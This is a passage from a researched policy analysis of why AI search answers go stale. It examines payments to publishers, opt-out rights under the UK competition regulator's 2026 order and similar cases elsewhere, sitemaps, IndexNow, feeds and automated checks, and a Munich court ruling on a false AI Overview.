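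To test whether neglected sources caused the errors, the researcher would correct the old pages in the saved results, change nothing else and ask again. Better upkeep could have fixed the wrong answers that this corrected. Giving the model the owner's current page directly, where one exists, would show how many errors the company running the engine could have fixed alone.

The share of errors that better upkeep would fix and the share that a better engine would fix would overlap. Suppose that, of 100 stale answers about museum hours, correcting the guides would fix 50, giving the model the museum's page would fix 90, and at least one of the two would fix every error. Then 40 could be fixed either way, 50 only by a better engine and 10 only by better upkeep. Publishers could truthfully claim that their work would prevent half the errors, and an engine's owner that it needs publishers for only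 a tenth. Closed restaurants have no owner's page to give the model, so the figure for better upkeep would probably be much larger.

A study like this would have to be large because stale answers are fairly rare. Walters and colleagues found that just under 4% of answers were stale. At that rate, collecting 100 stale answers for each kind of fact would take about 2,700 answers per kind.

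## Whether payments and opt-out rights would fund upkeep

Better software could prevent most of the stale answers that researchers have measured so far. But it can't find out how long the Berlin immigration office takes to process an application if Bouliane stops collecting that information, and somebody would have to pay for that work. The sums needn't be large. After losing 40% of its visits, the invented ticket-price page was $110 a year short of covering its costs. A payment of that size would have saved it, as long as the money reached the page's owner and the owner had a reason to spend it on checking.

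### What it would cost to replace the visits

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, websites lost about one click for every four searches with an AI Overview, or about 250 visits per 1,000 such searches. If a visit is worth 2 cents, compensating websites for those visits would cost $5, or half a cent per answer.

Google said in 2025 that it handles more than five trillion searches a year. If Overviews appeared on 41% of them, as in the experiment, paying half a cent for each of those searches would cost about $10 billion a year. That estimate is probably too high, because the experiment covered Americans on desktop computers and advertisers pay less to reach people in most other countries. Even $10 billion is about a twentieth of the $198 billion that Google's search business took in during 2024. Google could afford to pay this, but that doesn't mean it would do so voluntarily.

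Visits also bring publishers more than advertising revenue. Agarwal and Sen point out that visitors can become subscribers and show publishers what readers want. Licence fees replace neither benefit, and they could leave publishers financially dependent on Google. Agarwal and Sen suggest this may be why sites such as Reddit have hesitated to renew their licensing deals with the company.

Many sources never earned money from visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* examined 61,212 links that Overviews cited over 40 days and found visible advertisements on about 51% of the pages. The true share is at least that high, but a payment based on lost advertising would still be zero for a large group of sources. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* notes that Wikipedia is one of them. Wikipedia is estimated to have lost roughly 100 million visits a month. If Google paid what an ordinary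 site would have earned from those visits, at 1 to 3 cents each, the Wikimedia Foundation would receive between $11 million and $37 million a year, but the volunteers who check the articles would receive none of it.

Payment for each use would also send the most money to the topics people search for most. Sport accounted for about a third of the citations in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entertainment for 17%, and business and finance for 13%. Football results would therefore earn far more than visa rules, even though plenty of fans would update the results for free.

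### Fixed licences

Under a fixed licence, an AI company pays an agreed sum to use a publisher's material for some years. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. Most such contracts are confidential, and according to Brookings, publishers negotiate them without knowing how often the AI company uses their work or what commercial effect that use has.

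Some publishers hoped that a deal would bring them readers as well. At first, people clicked on links to publishers with deals far more often than on links to others. Brookings reports that by the last quarter of 2025 this advantage had almost disappeared, and click rates from AI systems had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

About 400 publishers, including the *Washington Post*, CNN and the *Financial Times*, take part in Google's licensing pilot for news. Abu-Fadel also mentions reports in The Information and Digiday that Google is testing payments for material used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. This second programme matters more for upkeep because publishers are losing visits to Overviews, but its terms aren't public.

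The Wikimedia Foundation also sells to AI companies, but it can't sell permission because anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, offers large users fast and reliable delivery of the same material. The free version limits what the foundation can charge, however valuable the facts are. The business was small in 2023–24, at 1.8% of revenue by Henner's figure.

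Fixed licences mostly go to nationally or globally known publishers, which are also the most able to sue. Brookings describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, publishers in smaller languages and specialist outlets as "effectively absent" from the market. A hobbyist's guide to museum hours or residence permits is smaller than any of these.

### Payment per fetch

Small sites can charge AI companies for each page they fetch, without negotiating with anyone, by joining a scheme such as Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare introduced in mid-2025. The site's owner sets a price, and when an AI company's crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with that price. The crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. Amazon has since launched a similar system for sites that use its cloud service. As Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*,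 these systems let publishers set a price but don't help them work out what it should be.

It is hard for a publisher to set the right price per fetch, because engines keep copies of the pages they fetch and reuse them for other users. Suppose one fetch serves 50 answers. To earn half a cent per answer, the publisher has to charge 25 cents per fetch. But its server log records only 20 fetches, not the 1,000 answers that came from them. If the publisher guesses that each fetch serves ten answers, it will charge 5 cents and collect $1 instead of the $5 it was due. If it guesses 500, it will charge $2.50, and the engine will probably use another publisher's page.

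A fee per fetch also makes it expensive for an engine to stay up to date. At 25 cents a fetch, fetching a page every hour costs $2,190 a year, and fetching it once a day costs $91. An engine that pays by the fetch will keep old copies longer, so its users may get yesterday's train times even though the railway corrected the page this morning. Publishers could avoid this by charging only when the page has changed since the last fetch, but that would reward pointless edits as much as corrections.

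Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets a website state its terms in machine-readable form. Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc. backed it early. The site adds a line to its robots.txt file pointing to the terms, which might set a fee per fetch, a fee per answer or only require a credit. RSL doesn't collect the fees itself. A site gets paid only if an AI engine's operator has it check the file and then chooses to pay, and most of the fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested don't check it.

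RSL's founders also set up a collective to negotiate for its members, much as songwriters' societies collect royalties from radio stations. The collective could be more useful to Bouliane than the standard, since no AI company will negotiate with him alone.

### Payment per use and shared revenue

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a Publisher Content Marketplace, which is meant to pay publishers according to how much value their material delivers in AI answers. The Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and the USA TODAY Company were among the first partners. Microsoft did not say in the announcement how it would calculate that value.

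Other companies share revenue with their sources. ProRata estimates how much of each answer came from each source and pays the sources in proportion. Perplexity, an answer engine, said in August 2025 that publishers would get 80% of the income from Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, and that it had set aside an initial $42.5 million. At half a cent per answer, the publishers' $4 would cover 800 answers a month, more than most subscribers are likely to ask for. The terms were generous, but they applied only to income from paying subscribers, and most people use answer engines for free.

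Mobius and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft Research, worked through how payment per use might be divided. Their software breaks each news article into "lego blocks", each of them a single fact or comment, and records every publisher that carried the block and when. They compared three rules:

- *Equal sharing* pays everyone who published the block the same.
- *First publication* pays only whoever published it first.
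- *Indispensability* pays most to publishers whose blocks the answer couldn't do without.

All three come from the same thought experiment, in which a reader goes through the relevant articles one at a time and pays each publisher for what its article adds to what she already knows. If she reads in random order and values each fact separately, the publishers of a fact get equal shares of the payment for it, on average. If she reads in order of publication, the first to publish a fact gets the whole payment for it. If she reads in random order but cares only about having the complete story, the money goes to the publishers that nobody can replace.

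The team tested the rules on 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States in the summer of 2026. When they compared the blocks only with the articles the engine had retrieved for a given question, 86% seemed to have a single source, and all three rules paid almost the same amounts. When they checked the blocks against an index of the whole news collection, only 27% had a single source, and a cited news fact had appeared in 22 publications on average. The choice of rule then affected who got the money. Established outlets with large newsrooms received 42% under equal sharing and 46% to 50% under first publication, while small publishers did worse under first publication.

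So an engine that pays whichever page it opens doesn't distinguish the page that reported a fact from one that copied it. Neither sharing payment equally nor paying the first page to publish works well for upkeep. The ticket price changes twice a year, and under the earlier formula for the best interval between checks, a guide checks it about ten times. Paying for first publication gives the guide nothing for the eight checks that find no change, and pays for the other two only if the guide publishes the new price before everyone else.

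Equal sharing has the opposite fault, because splitting the money among everyone who shows a fact can leave nobody with enough reason to check it. If people ask 100,000 questions a year about the ticket price and publishers are paid half a cent per answer, the total is $500. Split among 22 publishers that show the price, that is about $23 each, which barely covers one $20 check, so none of them would bother. A single publisher that received the whole $500, and lost it whenever its price was out of date, would check every 73 days.

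The index also records what publishers printed, not whether it was true, and Mobius and colleagues state that none of their rules makes payment depend on truth. They consider this less serious than it sounds, because little of the news that people read is invented. That is a fair defence for news, but it doesn't cover facts that were true and then changed. The Louvre once charged €15 for a ticket, for example. If an engine repeats that price today, equal sharing pays every site that hasn't corrected it.

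Paying for volume alone would be worse for upkeep. Shutterstock, which licenses its picture library to AI developers, divides the income among photographers according to how much each contributed. Chaimanowong warns that such schemes can encourage people to submit large amounts of AI-made material to increase their share. A publisher paid by the page would likewise earn more by adding new pages about the Louvre, but not by correcting the old ones.

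### What each payment rewards

Whether payments would fund upkeep depends heavily on the terms, as the ticket-price page shows. The page earns 2 cents from each reader who sees the right price. Each check costs $20, and running the page costs $1,000 a year on top of that. Suppose the page loses 40,000 of its 100,000 annual visits and an AI company pays $800 a year to make up for them.

| Payment | Best time between checks | Share of time the price is wrong | Left after fixed costs |
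|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (100,000 visits) | 37 days | 10% | $600 |
| None (60,000 visits) | 47 days | 13% | −$110 |
| Fixed fee of $800 | 47 days | 13% | $690 |
| 2 cents for each lost reader, paid only while the price is right | 37 days | 10% | $600 |

The fixed fee makes the page profitable again and leaves the owner slightly better off than before, because the $800 arrives whether the price is right or wrong. For the same reason, it doesn't make the owner check any sooner. Only the payment that stops when the price is out of date brings the interval between checks back to 37 days.

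Even the fixed fee keeps the page up to date only if the owner would lose the fee by abandoning the page. Few licences work like that. A licence usually covers a whole website or company, and no one at the AI company is likely to notice that one page about museum tickets is no longer updated. If the $800 comes in regardless, the owner makes $690 a year by maintaining the page, but about $1,320 in the first year and about $870 in the second if it stops. The fee may improve the publisher's finances, and the publisher may care about its reputation or about renewing the contract, but the fee itself gives it no reason to check this page.

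A payment for each use falls somewhere between the two. The publisher loses it if the engine stops using the page, so the publisher has a reason to keep the engine using it. Models rely heavily on dates when they choose between conflicting pages, so the easiest way to do that may be to change the date at the top of the page without updating a price listed on it.

Paying only for correct facts would require someone to decide which facts are correct, and they would have to check the publisher's page rather than the AI's answer. In Walters and colleagues' tests, most of the pages cited for stale answers contradicted those answers. A rule that cut payments to the cited publisher would, in most of these cases, have punished it for the engine's mistake.

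### Chan's remedies

In Chan's model, platforms deplete the web because they undervalue future content. Chan proposes four remedies. Royalties to make up for lost visits, and extra pay for "keystone" topics (presumably those on which much other information depends), would replace lost money. Audits of where answers come from and audits of human-made information would replace the evidence about quality that visits used to provide.

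The royalties require somebody to estimate visits that never happened. Google could do this by hiding Overviews from a random 1% of its users all year, as Agarwal and Sen did with their volunteers, and counting their visits to each site. If a site would have had 100,000 visits a year without Overviews, this group would make about 1,000 of them, with a chance variation of only about 3%. For a site that would have had 1,000 visits, the expected count would be about ten, and the actual count could easily be seven or thirteen. A true loss of 40% could look like 14% or 54%. Small sites would have to accept an average rate for sites of their kind.

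This method would have the useful side effect of reducing the royalty for an outdated page, but only if readers notice the problem and stop visiting, so that its visits from the 1% fall. The method also can't measure the visits that websites lose because people have left Google for a chatbot. And Google would hold all the data used to calculate its own bill, so outsiders would need to check its figures.

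Audits are more promising for upkeep and can be inexpensive. Suppose an auditor checks the ticket-price page once a year, on an unpredictable day, and the owner forfeits that year's $800 if the price is wrong. A page that is wrong 10% of the time then loses $80 a year on average, the same as if someone checked it every day. The owner's best interval returns to 37 days, and the audit costs about $20. Checking one page in ten and fining owners ten times the fee would cost a tenth as much and give the same average incentive, but one failed audit could ruin a small site.

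The auditor needs to know the right answer. That is easy for a ticket price, which the museum publishes, but much harder for the real waiting time at the Berlin immigration office. An auditor there would have to survey applicants, which is most of the work Bouliane does. For facts without an owner, auditing the maintainer can cost nearly as much as replacing the maintainer.

Extra pay for keystone topics addresses a different weakness of the royalties, which is that they depend on the number of questions people ask. At half a cent per answer, a permit guide that costs $1,200 a year to maintain needs 240,000 answers a year. A village museum's opening hours, with 1,000 questions, would bring in $5. A supplement could fill the gap, but someone must choose the topics, and every publisher will argue for its own. The list would probably work best if it left out facts whose owners already want them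 known, and sport, which fans already keep up to date. That leaves facts such as closures, waiting times and reliability records.

If Chan is right that the platform undervalues future content, it won't pay for that content voluntarily. A regulator would have to make it pay, or publishers would have to be able to refuse to let it use their work.

### The British right to refuse

Until 2026 a website couldn't easily keep its pages out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from its search results. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed rules to change this, which it explains in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must let websites keep their pages out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and its other AI products while staying in ordinary search, and it may not rank them lower for doing so. The rules define a publisher as anyone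 who puts content on the web, so they cover Bouliane and the Louvre as well as the *Guardian*.

PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* notes that sites can also refuse to let Google train its AI models on their pages, though Google need not remove what its models have already learned from them. Google may still use open datasets that contain the same pages. Most of the duties took effect in early December 2026, six months after the decision, and Google has until March 2027 to let sites refuse page by page. The order covers only what British users see, but Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Google will offer the controls worldwide.

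Google must also tell sites how often their pages appear in its AI features and how often people click on them. It began testing reports of appearances with some British sites in June 2026 and added click figures in December. The number of appearances may be more useful than clicks to a publisher setting a price, because it approximates how many answers a page has contributed to, which the publisher can't learn from a log of fetches. The order doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to report these figures.

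The order doesn't require Google to pay anybody. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*, a law firm's commentary, says this limits the order's practical effect. It also reports that a trade body for magazine publishers criticised the lack of separate controls for each feature, which means a site can't refuse AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode. In January, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) said the regulator would wait 12 months to see how the first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content. In June the CMA said it would bring that work forward if necessary.

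Many publishers asked the CMA to go further and make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, which they thought would be easier to monitor. The CMA judged that both approaches could work, but that separate crawlers would cost more for Google and for the many websites that would receive the extra traffic.

### Does refusing help?

Agarwal and Sen argue that a right to refuse won't bring back many visits, because Google would still show an Overview, written from other pages. In 1,000 searches that show an Overview, a site that gets a tenth of the clicks receives 37 visits, perhaps three of them from links inside the Overview. Without Overviews, it would receive 62. If it refuses, it loses those three visits, keeps the other 34 and does not regain the 25 it lost to the Overview. Radsch makes the same case against letting publishers "opt-out one at a time". Some publishers also told the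 CMA that they would feel unable to refuse because Overviews are now so prominent.

The reply is that the right to refuse matters mainly for bargaining, not for visits. Publishers can't negotiate a price for content they can't withhold, and the CMA says the new controls will put them "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals". It will watch for new deals between publishers and Google as a sign of this. In weighing the costs of the order, it also reasoned that Google could limit any loss of quality by buying the content it needs.

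A publisher's threat to opt out is weaker when more others have the same fact. When 22 publishers carry a typical news fact, Google loses nothing if one of them refuses. Even if each had a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 22 refused would be only about one in ten. News about a war is an extreme case, but hundreds of websites give the Louvre's hours, and the museum would never refuse. The threat can work for the 27% of blocks with a single source. If only Bouliane knows the current waiting time in Berlin, his refusal removes it from Google's answers.

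This is a better argument for the right to refuse than the one publishers usually make, because the right gives the most power to people who collect facts that nobody else has. But Google may not mind leaving out the Berlin waiting time, since hardly anybody asks for it. And if an old forum post gives a waiting time from 2023, the Overview can use that instead, so Bouliane's refusal would make the answer worse without earning him any money.

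Page-by-page control could make this more common, because it would create the same bias within a single site that blocking AI crawlers creates between sites. Publishers will withhold the pages that cost them most to maintain and leave the neglected ones open. Agarwal and Sen worry more broadly that answers could get worse if many good publishers withdraw. That would harm users in the short run, but refusing would put pressure on Google only if answers did get worse.

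Acting together would help small sites more than any control panel, but an earlier European example isn't encouraging. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave publishers a right to refuse or charge, and one response to the CMA's consultation argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined that right. The response asked for compulsory licensing.

### Cases in the EU, Brazil, India and the United States

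The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google in December 2025. It suspects that Google used publishers' work for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. Unlike the British order, this case has been about payment from the start. The German broadcaster DW quotes the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, as saying that the Commission is also looking at whether Google disadvantaged rival AI developers. The investigation has no legal deadline.

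The British opt-out may already be affecting the EU's antitrust investigation. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that in late summer 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out. If most say that they can't afford to, the Commission will have some evidence that a right to refuse isn't enough. A separate decision under the EU's Digital Markets Act fined Google €460 million over nine of its search services, but Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) notes that the decision doesn't cover AI Overviews.

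Brazil's case is older, dating from 2019, when the competition authority, CADE, began looking at Google's use of news. On 23 April 2026 its tribunal voted unanimously for a full investigation, citing changes in Google's conduct since then (Reuters, *Brazil regulator approves deeper probe into Google's news content use*, 2026). CADE (2026) describes the suspected offence as exploitative abuse of dominance, meaning that a company uses its power to impose unfair terms on those who depend on it. The proceeding formally opened in May, and Google had 30 days to present its defence. The investigators will also examine whether Google makes outlets less visible if they opt out of Overviews (Martins, *Brazil's Competition Watchdog Opens Google Probe Over Publisher Pay*, 2026), a practice the British order forbids.

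India's competition authority is examining Google's AI search and its effect on publishers as well, Radsch writes.

American publishers have had the least success. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to order an opt-out because no publisher had testified, writing that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Abu-Fadel reports that Mehta has since dismissed antitrust claims by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by newspapers in Arkansas. Radsch thinks Agarwal and Sen's experiment supplies the missing evidence, too late for the search case but in time for the others.

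All these cases concern Google's dominance in search, so a win would do nothing about OpenAI, which has no such position. A competition authority would also be an odd judge of whether a museum guide is up to date. Brookings would go further and have governments set the rates, under a licence that covers all AI companies and lets individual publishers withdraw to make their own deals. A law of this kind could impose conditions, such as random audits, that no single publisher could get into a contract. It could also name who must be included, which Brookings wants for local and independent media. Brookings cites as precedents the Australian and Canadian codes that push platforms to bargain with publishers. Both countries wrote those codes for news businesses, so a guide to residence permits would not have qualified for payment under either.

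## Whether update signals, data feeds and automated checks can keep facts current

Payments and opt-out rights might keep Bouliane collecting waiting times, but they don't get a corrected fact from his page into an AI answer. Websites can do that by announcing that a page has changed or by sending the new fact straight to the company behind the engine. The company can also use software to check facts itself, which matters most when nobody has told it about a change.

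### Announcing that a page has changed

A sitemap is a file that lists a website's pages for search engines and can include the date each page last changed. A crawler can use these dates to skip unchanged pages and reach corrected ones sooner. Many website owners get the dates automatically, because WordPress, the most common software for building websites, has supported them since version 6.5.

The dates in sitemaps are useful only if they are true, and owners who want more attention from crawlers have a reason to make them look recent. Google's *Build and submit a sitemap* says the company uses the dates only if they are "consistently and verifiably" accurate, for example when they match the changes its crawler finds. Gary Illyes of Google told Search Engine Journal, "we either trust it or we don't." Google ignores two other fields, where owners can state how often a page changes and how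 important it is. Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023) explains that owners' ratings of importance generally don't match reality.

According to Microsoft data reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap*, 58% of the sites known to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, have a sitemap. Of those sitemaps, 84% include last-modified dates, and 79% of the dated ones are correct throughout. Together, these figures imply that roughly 38% of sites have reliable dates.

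Even a reliable date applies to the whole page, not to any particular fact on it. When somebody adds an autumn exhibition to Sortiraparis's page on the Louvre, the page's new date is accurate, but the €15 ticket price also appears under that date, whether or not anyone has checked it. Careful maintainers have the opposite problem. The guide in the earlier example checks its ticket price about ten times a year and finds no change in eight of those checks, but a sitemap has no field to show that a fact was checked and is still right. An owner who changed the date anyway would give Google a reason to distrust that date.

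Structured data could fix this, because it can date the fact itself. In schema.org, the vocabulary most sites use for it, a museum can state its Friday hours with the first and last day they apply. But a museum rarely knows in advance when its hours will change, and a guide is even less likely to know. The data also sits in a hidden block, which is one more copy to correct, and visitors can't report mistakes they can't see. The fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't read these blocks.

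Websites can also limit how long a copy of a page may be reused, but engines mostly ignore the limit. Chen and colleagues point to a problem that would remain even if engines obeyed it. The web's rules treat a whole page as current or stale, but retrieval software often stores passages and combines them with passages from other sites, and no rule covers how long a passage stays fresh.

A simpler improvement would be to show users how old the information is. Anthropic's developer service already reports when it collected a page and lets developers request a fresh copy. Chen and colleagues found neither feature at OpenAI or xAI, and none of the services shows users the age of the copy. Someone who saw "collected nine days ago" next to a train time would probably check the time again.

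### Instant notices

IndexNow lets a website report a changed page instead of waiting for a crawler to find it. The website's software sends the page's address to a central server, which passes it on to Bing, Amazon, Yandex, Naver, Seznam.cz and Yep. Each company then decides whether to crawl the page. Bing's *IndexNow*, a presentation to internet engineers, doesn't list Google as a partner, so the system is limited in what it can do for Google's AI Overviews.

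Many websites use IndexNow because popular plug-ins and hosting services have built it in. Bing's *IndexNow adoption gains momentum* attributed 7% of the new pages that people clicked in its results to IndexNow in August 2022. Search Engine Land's *Bing Webmaster Tools gains new IndexNow Insights & top SEO insights report* put the share of clicked results at 17% by March 2024, and the later presentation puts the share of newly indexed pages at 50%. The three figures may not measure quite the same thing. They also mostly concern new pages, and Bing doesn't seem to have published how much sooner a correction reaches its results through IndexNow.

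IndexNow notices go out only after somebody saves a change. An engine receives no notice about a guide neglected since 2023 or about a page whose facts haven't changed since then, so it can't distinguish the two. IndexNow can shorten the delay between a correction and its appearance in answers, but not the delay between an event and the correction, which is the one that lost visits would lengthen.

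### One price change by several routes

With a feed, an owner sends the facts instead of waiting for software to find them on a page. Suppose a hardware store raises the price of a drill from €89 to €99 at 9:00 a.m. on Monday. The table shows when the new price could first appear in an answer. The half-hour and one-day copies resemble those that Chen and colleagues measured, and the other intervals are invented.

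| Route | New price available from |
|---|---|
| The engine opens the store's page for every question | Monday 9:00 |
| The store sends each change at once, and the engine loads new data every 15 minutes | Monday 9:15 at the latest |
| The engine reuses a copy made at 8:50 for half an hour | Monday 9:20 |
| The store exports its whole feed at 2:00 every night | Tuesday 2:00 |
| The engine reuses a copy made at 8:50 for a day | Tuesday 8:50 |
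| A crawler visits the page every ten days | Saturday, on average |

A feed can be slower than the page itself. The nightly export is 17 hours late, while an engine that opens the page gets the current price immediately. The feed's advantage is that it identifies which figure is the current price. A product page may also show the old price crossed out, the price of a bundle and the prices of four other drills, and the engine may not be able to read the page if JavaScript fills in the figures.

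The store has to prepare the feed and keep it consistent with what is on its shelves. Bing recommends on its blog that merchants also use IndexNow, so that product changes show up sooner and fewer ads contradict the shop's page. For a small store that enters its prices by hand, the feed is one more copy to correct.

### Who checks that a feed is honest

A dishonest store could put €89 in the feed and charge €99 at the checkout. An engine's owner can catch this by sending a crawler to compare the feed with the store's page, as Google does for its shopping listings. So feeds don't remove the need for crawling, though confirming a known price is easier than finding it.

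The comparison is between two statements by the store. It works for prices because the checkout has to show what the customer will pay, but it can't catch an outdated hygiene badge if the restaurant's owner leaves last year's rating in both the business profile and the website, because the two will match.

Users provide an outside check on business profiles because they can report wrong hours. But a competitor can also falsely report that a restaurant has closed. Google therefore has to weigh information from an owner with a stake in the answer against reports from strangers whose motives it doesn't know. The owner is nearly always more reliable on opening hours, but strangers are more reliable on closures because the owner of a closed business may never log in again.

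Wikipedia and Wikidata offer a different kind of feed, a public stream of edits as volunteers make them. An engine that follows it can get the name of a museum's new director seconds after an editor saves it. Vandalism arrives just as quickly, so it makes sense to wait until other editors have had time to correct it. If a museum changes its director every six years, waiting a day makes the answer wrong for about one day in 2,200. The stream saves the engine time, but it still depends on volunteers to make the edits.

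### Software that observes and software that asks

Software can observe some facts directly, such as the price on a web page, a train's position from its transmitter, a river's level from a gauge, or whether an online shop will accept an order. No reader or volunteer has to report these facts, so they can stay current however far visits fall, as long as somebody keeps the sensor or page running.

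Other facts change because of events that software can't observe directly, such as a café closing or the Berlin immigration office starting to ask for a document that its website doesn't mention. Software can only look for signs that the café has closed, such as a dead phone line, a booking page with no tables and an end to new reviews. All three would also happen during a renovation. The immigration office's new requirement leaves no trace until an applicant tells somebody.

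Asking the source directly is a middle way, and Google has for some years used automated voice software to phone businesses and confirm their hours. There seems to be no independent test of its accuracy. A village museum whose price changes twice a year might be the subject of 1,000 questions a year, each worth 2 cents to an engine that answers correctly. That is $20 a year, which a single $20 check would use up. If an automated call costs 20 cents, the earlier formula gives a call every 37 days, or about $2 a year. The museum would then be checked as often as the popular guide with 100,000 readers.

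The calls also take up the museum staff's time. If ten companies each called every 37 days, the museum would get about 100 calls a year, or more than three hours on the phone at two minutes a call. Some museums would stop answering, or leave a recording that goes out of date. One shared directory that all the engines consulted would need only ten calls a year, but each company would have an incentive to let the others pay for it.

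A call also gets only what the person answering knows and wants to say. The restaurant will confirm that it opens on Mondays. The immigration office will give its official processing time, the figure that Bouliane's readers used to correct.

### Bots and AI tools on wikis

Bots already keep many of Wikipedia's figures current, but they copy them from a table that somebody else maintains, such as a census. Operators need the community's approval before their bots can edit at scale. The English edition's ban on AI-written content is even stricter. A tool that flags suspicious statements for a person to correct fits these rules much better than one that rewrites the article.

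Whether such a tool would help volunteers depends on how often it flags correct statements. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 statements are stale, and that the tool finds 90% of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 180 stale statements and 490 correct ones, so nearly three out of four flags would waste an editor's time. If each flag took five minutes to check, editors would spend about 19 minutes per real correction. If the tool wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the correct statements, about four in five flags would be right and each correction would take about six minutes. Because most statements are correct, a tool that sounds accurate can still be more trouble than it's worth.

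Grokipedia doesn't require volunteers' approval. Each article shows how long ago Grok last checked it, which a sitemap can't do. This information would be valuable if readers could see which sources Grok had compared. Otherwise, it may mean only that the model reread its own article and found no problems.

### Old facts under new dates

AI-written pages can make old facts look new. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for an article called "Paris museums in 2026", and the chatbot takes the Louvre's Friday closing time, 9:45, from an old guide. A website publishes the article with a November 2026 date. An engine that compares it with older pages may then cite the outdated time because it has the most recent date. The next person who uses that engine to write an article may spread the error further.

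Each copy also reduces the effect of later corrections. Suppose the museum's page gives the right time and ten guides give the old one. If people then publish 99 more pages, each copied from a random existing page, about ten of the 110 pages will be right, the same share as before. Correcting one guide would have raised that share by nine percentage points when there were 11 pages, but will raise it by less than one when there are 110. About 90 of the 100 wrong pages will also have a recent date.

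It is uncertain how much of this is already happening. The marketing firm Graphite took the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions and ran them through a program that detects AI writing. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* reports that the program classed 38.9% of the pages as at least partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Such programs make mistakes, and an article written with a chatbot's help may still contain carefully checked facts. Most of the questions were requests for recommendations, which attract a lot of marketing copy.

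Graphite also simulated what happens when a model reads its own earlier answers. In each round, a model answered a question several times from a set of web pages. Graphite then had the model turn one answer into an article, added the article to the pages and asked again. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one simulation about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, one streamer went from appearing in half the answers to appearing in all of them, and another who had appeared often disappeared. Adding a single article could be enough to start the process, because the model cited its own writing more than the other pages, even after Graphite accounted for quality. Without such articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

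These simulations probably exaggerate the speed, because people published nothing new in the meantime. Graphite also left out factual questions, reasoning that a question with one right answer should always get the same answer, which is true only until the right answer changes. Nothing in the process favours the current closing time over the old one, so a model might settle on 9:45 just as firmly, but nobody seems to have run that simulation.

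Hu and colleagues came closer to testing stale facts, in a harder version of their test with outdated and off-target pages. They took outdated pages and gave them new publication dates without changing the text. They also had a model invent false pages by swapping names in correct ones, and put both kinds among the pages that models had to answer from. The results for GPT-5.4-mini show how much harm this did:

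| Pages the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the correct pages | 71% |
| Also outdated pages with their real dates | 65% |
| Also pages that answer a slightly different question | 56% |
| Also redated and invented pages | 43% |
| The same, with the pages' web addresses hidden | 34% |

The test doesn't separate redated pages from invented ones, so it can't show how much damage the new dates did alone. It may also understate the problem, because the false pages had deliberately suspicious addresses. The model used that clue, since it did worse without it, and its accuracy fell by about 24 points when the researchers swapped the addresses of good and bad pages. A city guide with a respectable name and an old closing time would give no such warning, and a model might choose it over Bouliane's site, which is correct but little known.

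Asking a model to vet each page before answering helps only sometimes. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on the set with redated and invented pages from 43% to 58%, but didn't help when the only distracting pages were old ones with correct dates. The extra step lowered the score of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 35% to 20%.

Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* how engineers at the Chinese search company Baidu changed the way their engine judges whether information is current. Its ordinary search compares a page's publication date with how recent a result the question seems to need. For AI answers, they added a test of whether the information still applies to the time, version or stage of a policy that the user is asking about, and whether something has replaced it. They report better answers after this and other changes. The test can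 work only if some page contains the newer fact.

It might help to date a fact by when it first appeared on the web rather than by the date of the page it is on. Mobius and colleagues' index, built to divide payments, already records who published each news fact and when. Such an index would date the Louvre's 9:45 closing time to before May 2024, however many articles had repeated it since. The rule should apply only when pages disagree, because old facts can still be true. The Louvre, for example, has closed on Tuesdays since 1946.

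### Whether liability gives engines a reason to check

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for false AI answers, and the best-known ruling is German. LG München I (2026), a judgment of a Munich regional court dated 28 May, concerns two related publishing companies. Google suggested the word "scam" to people searching for one company's name. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never took place. Google's software had confused the publishers with other companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

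German law usually protects search engines. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a company that merely lists other people's pages becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that an Overview is Google's own statement, because the software rewrites and arranges the material and adds claims that the sources don't contain. It also refused to extend to Overviews the protection that search engines have as indispensable guides to the web, reasoning that people can use the web without them. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that a false statement isn't excused because users can check it, and that a summary nobody could rely on would be of little use.

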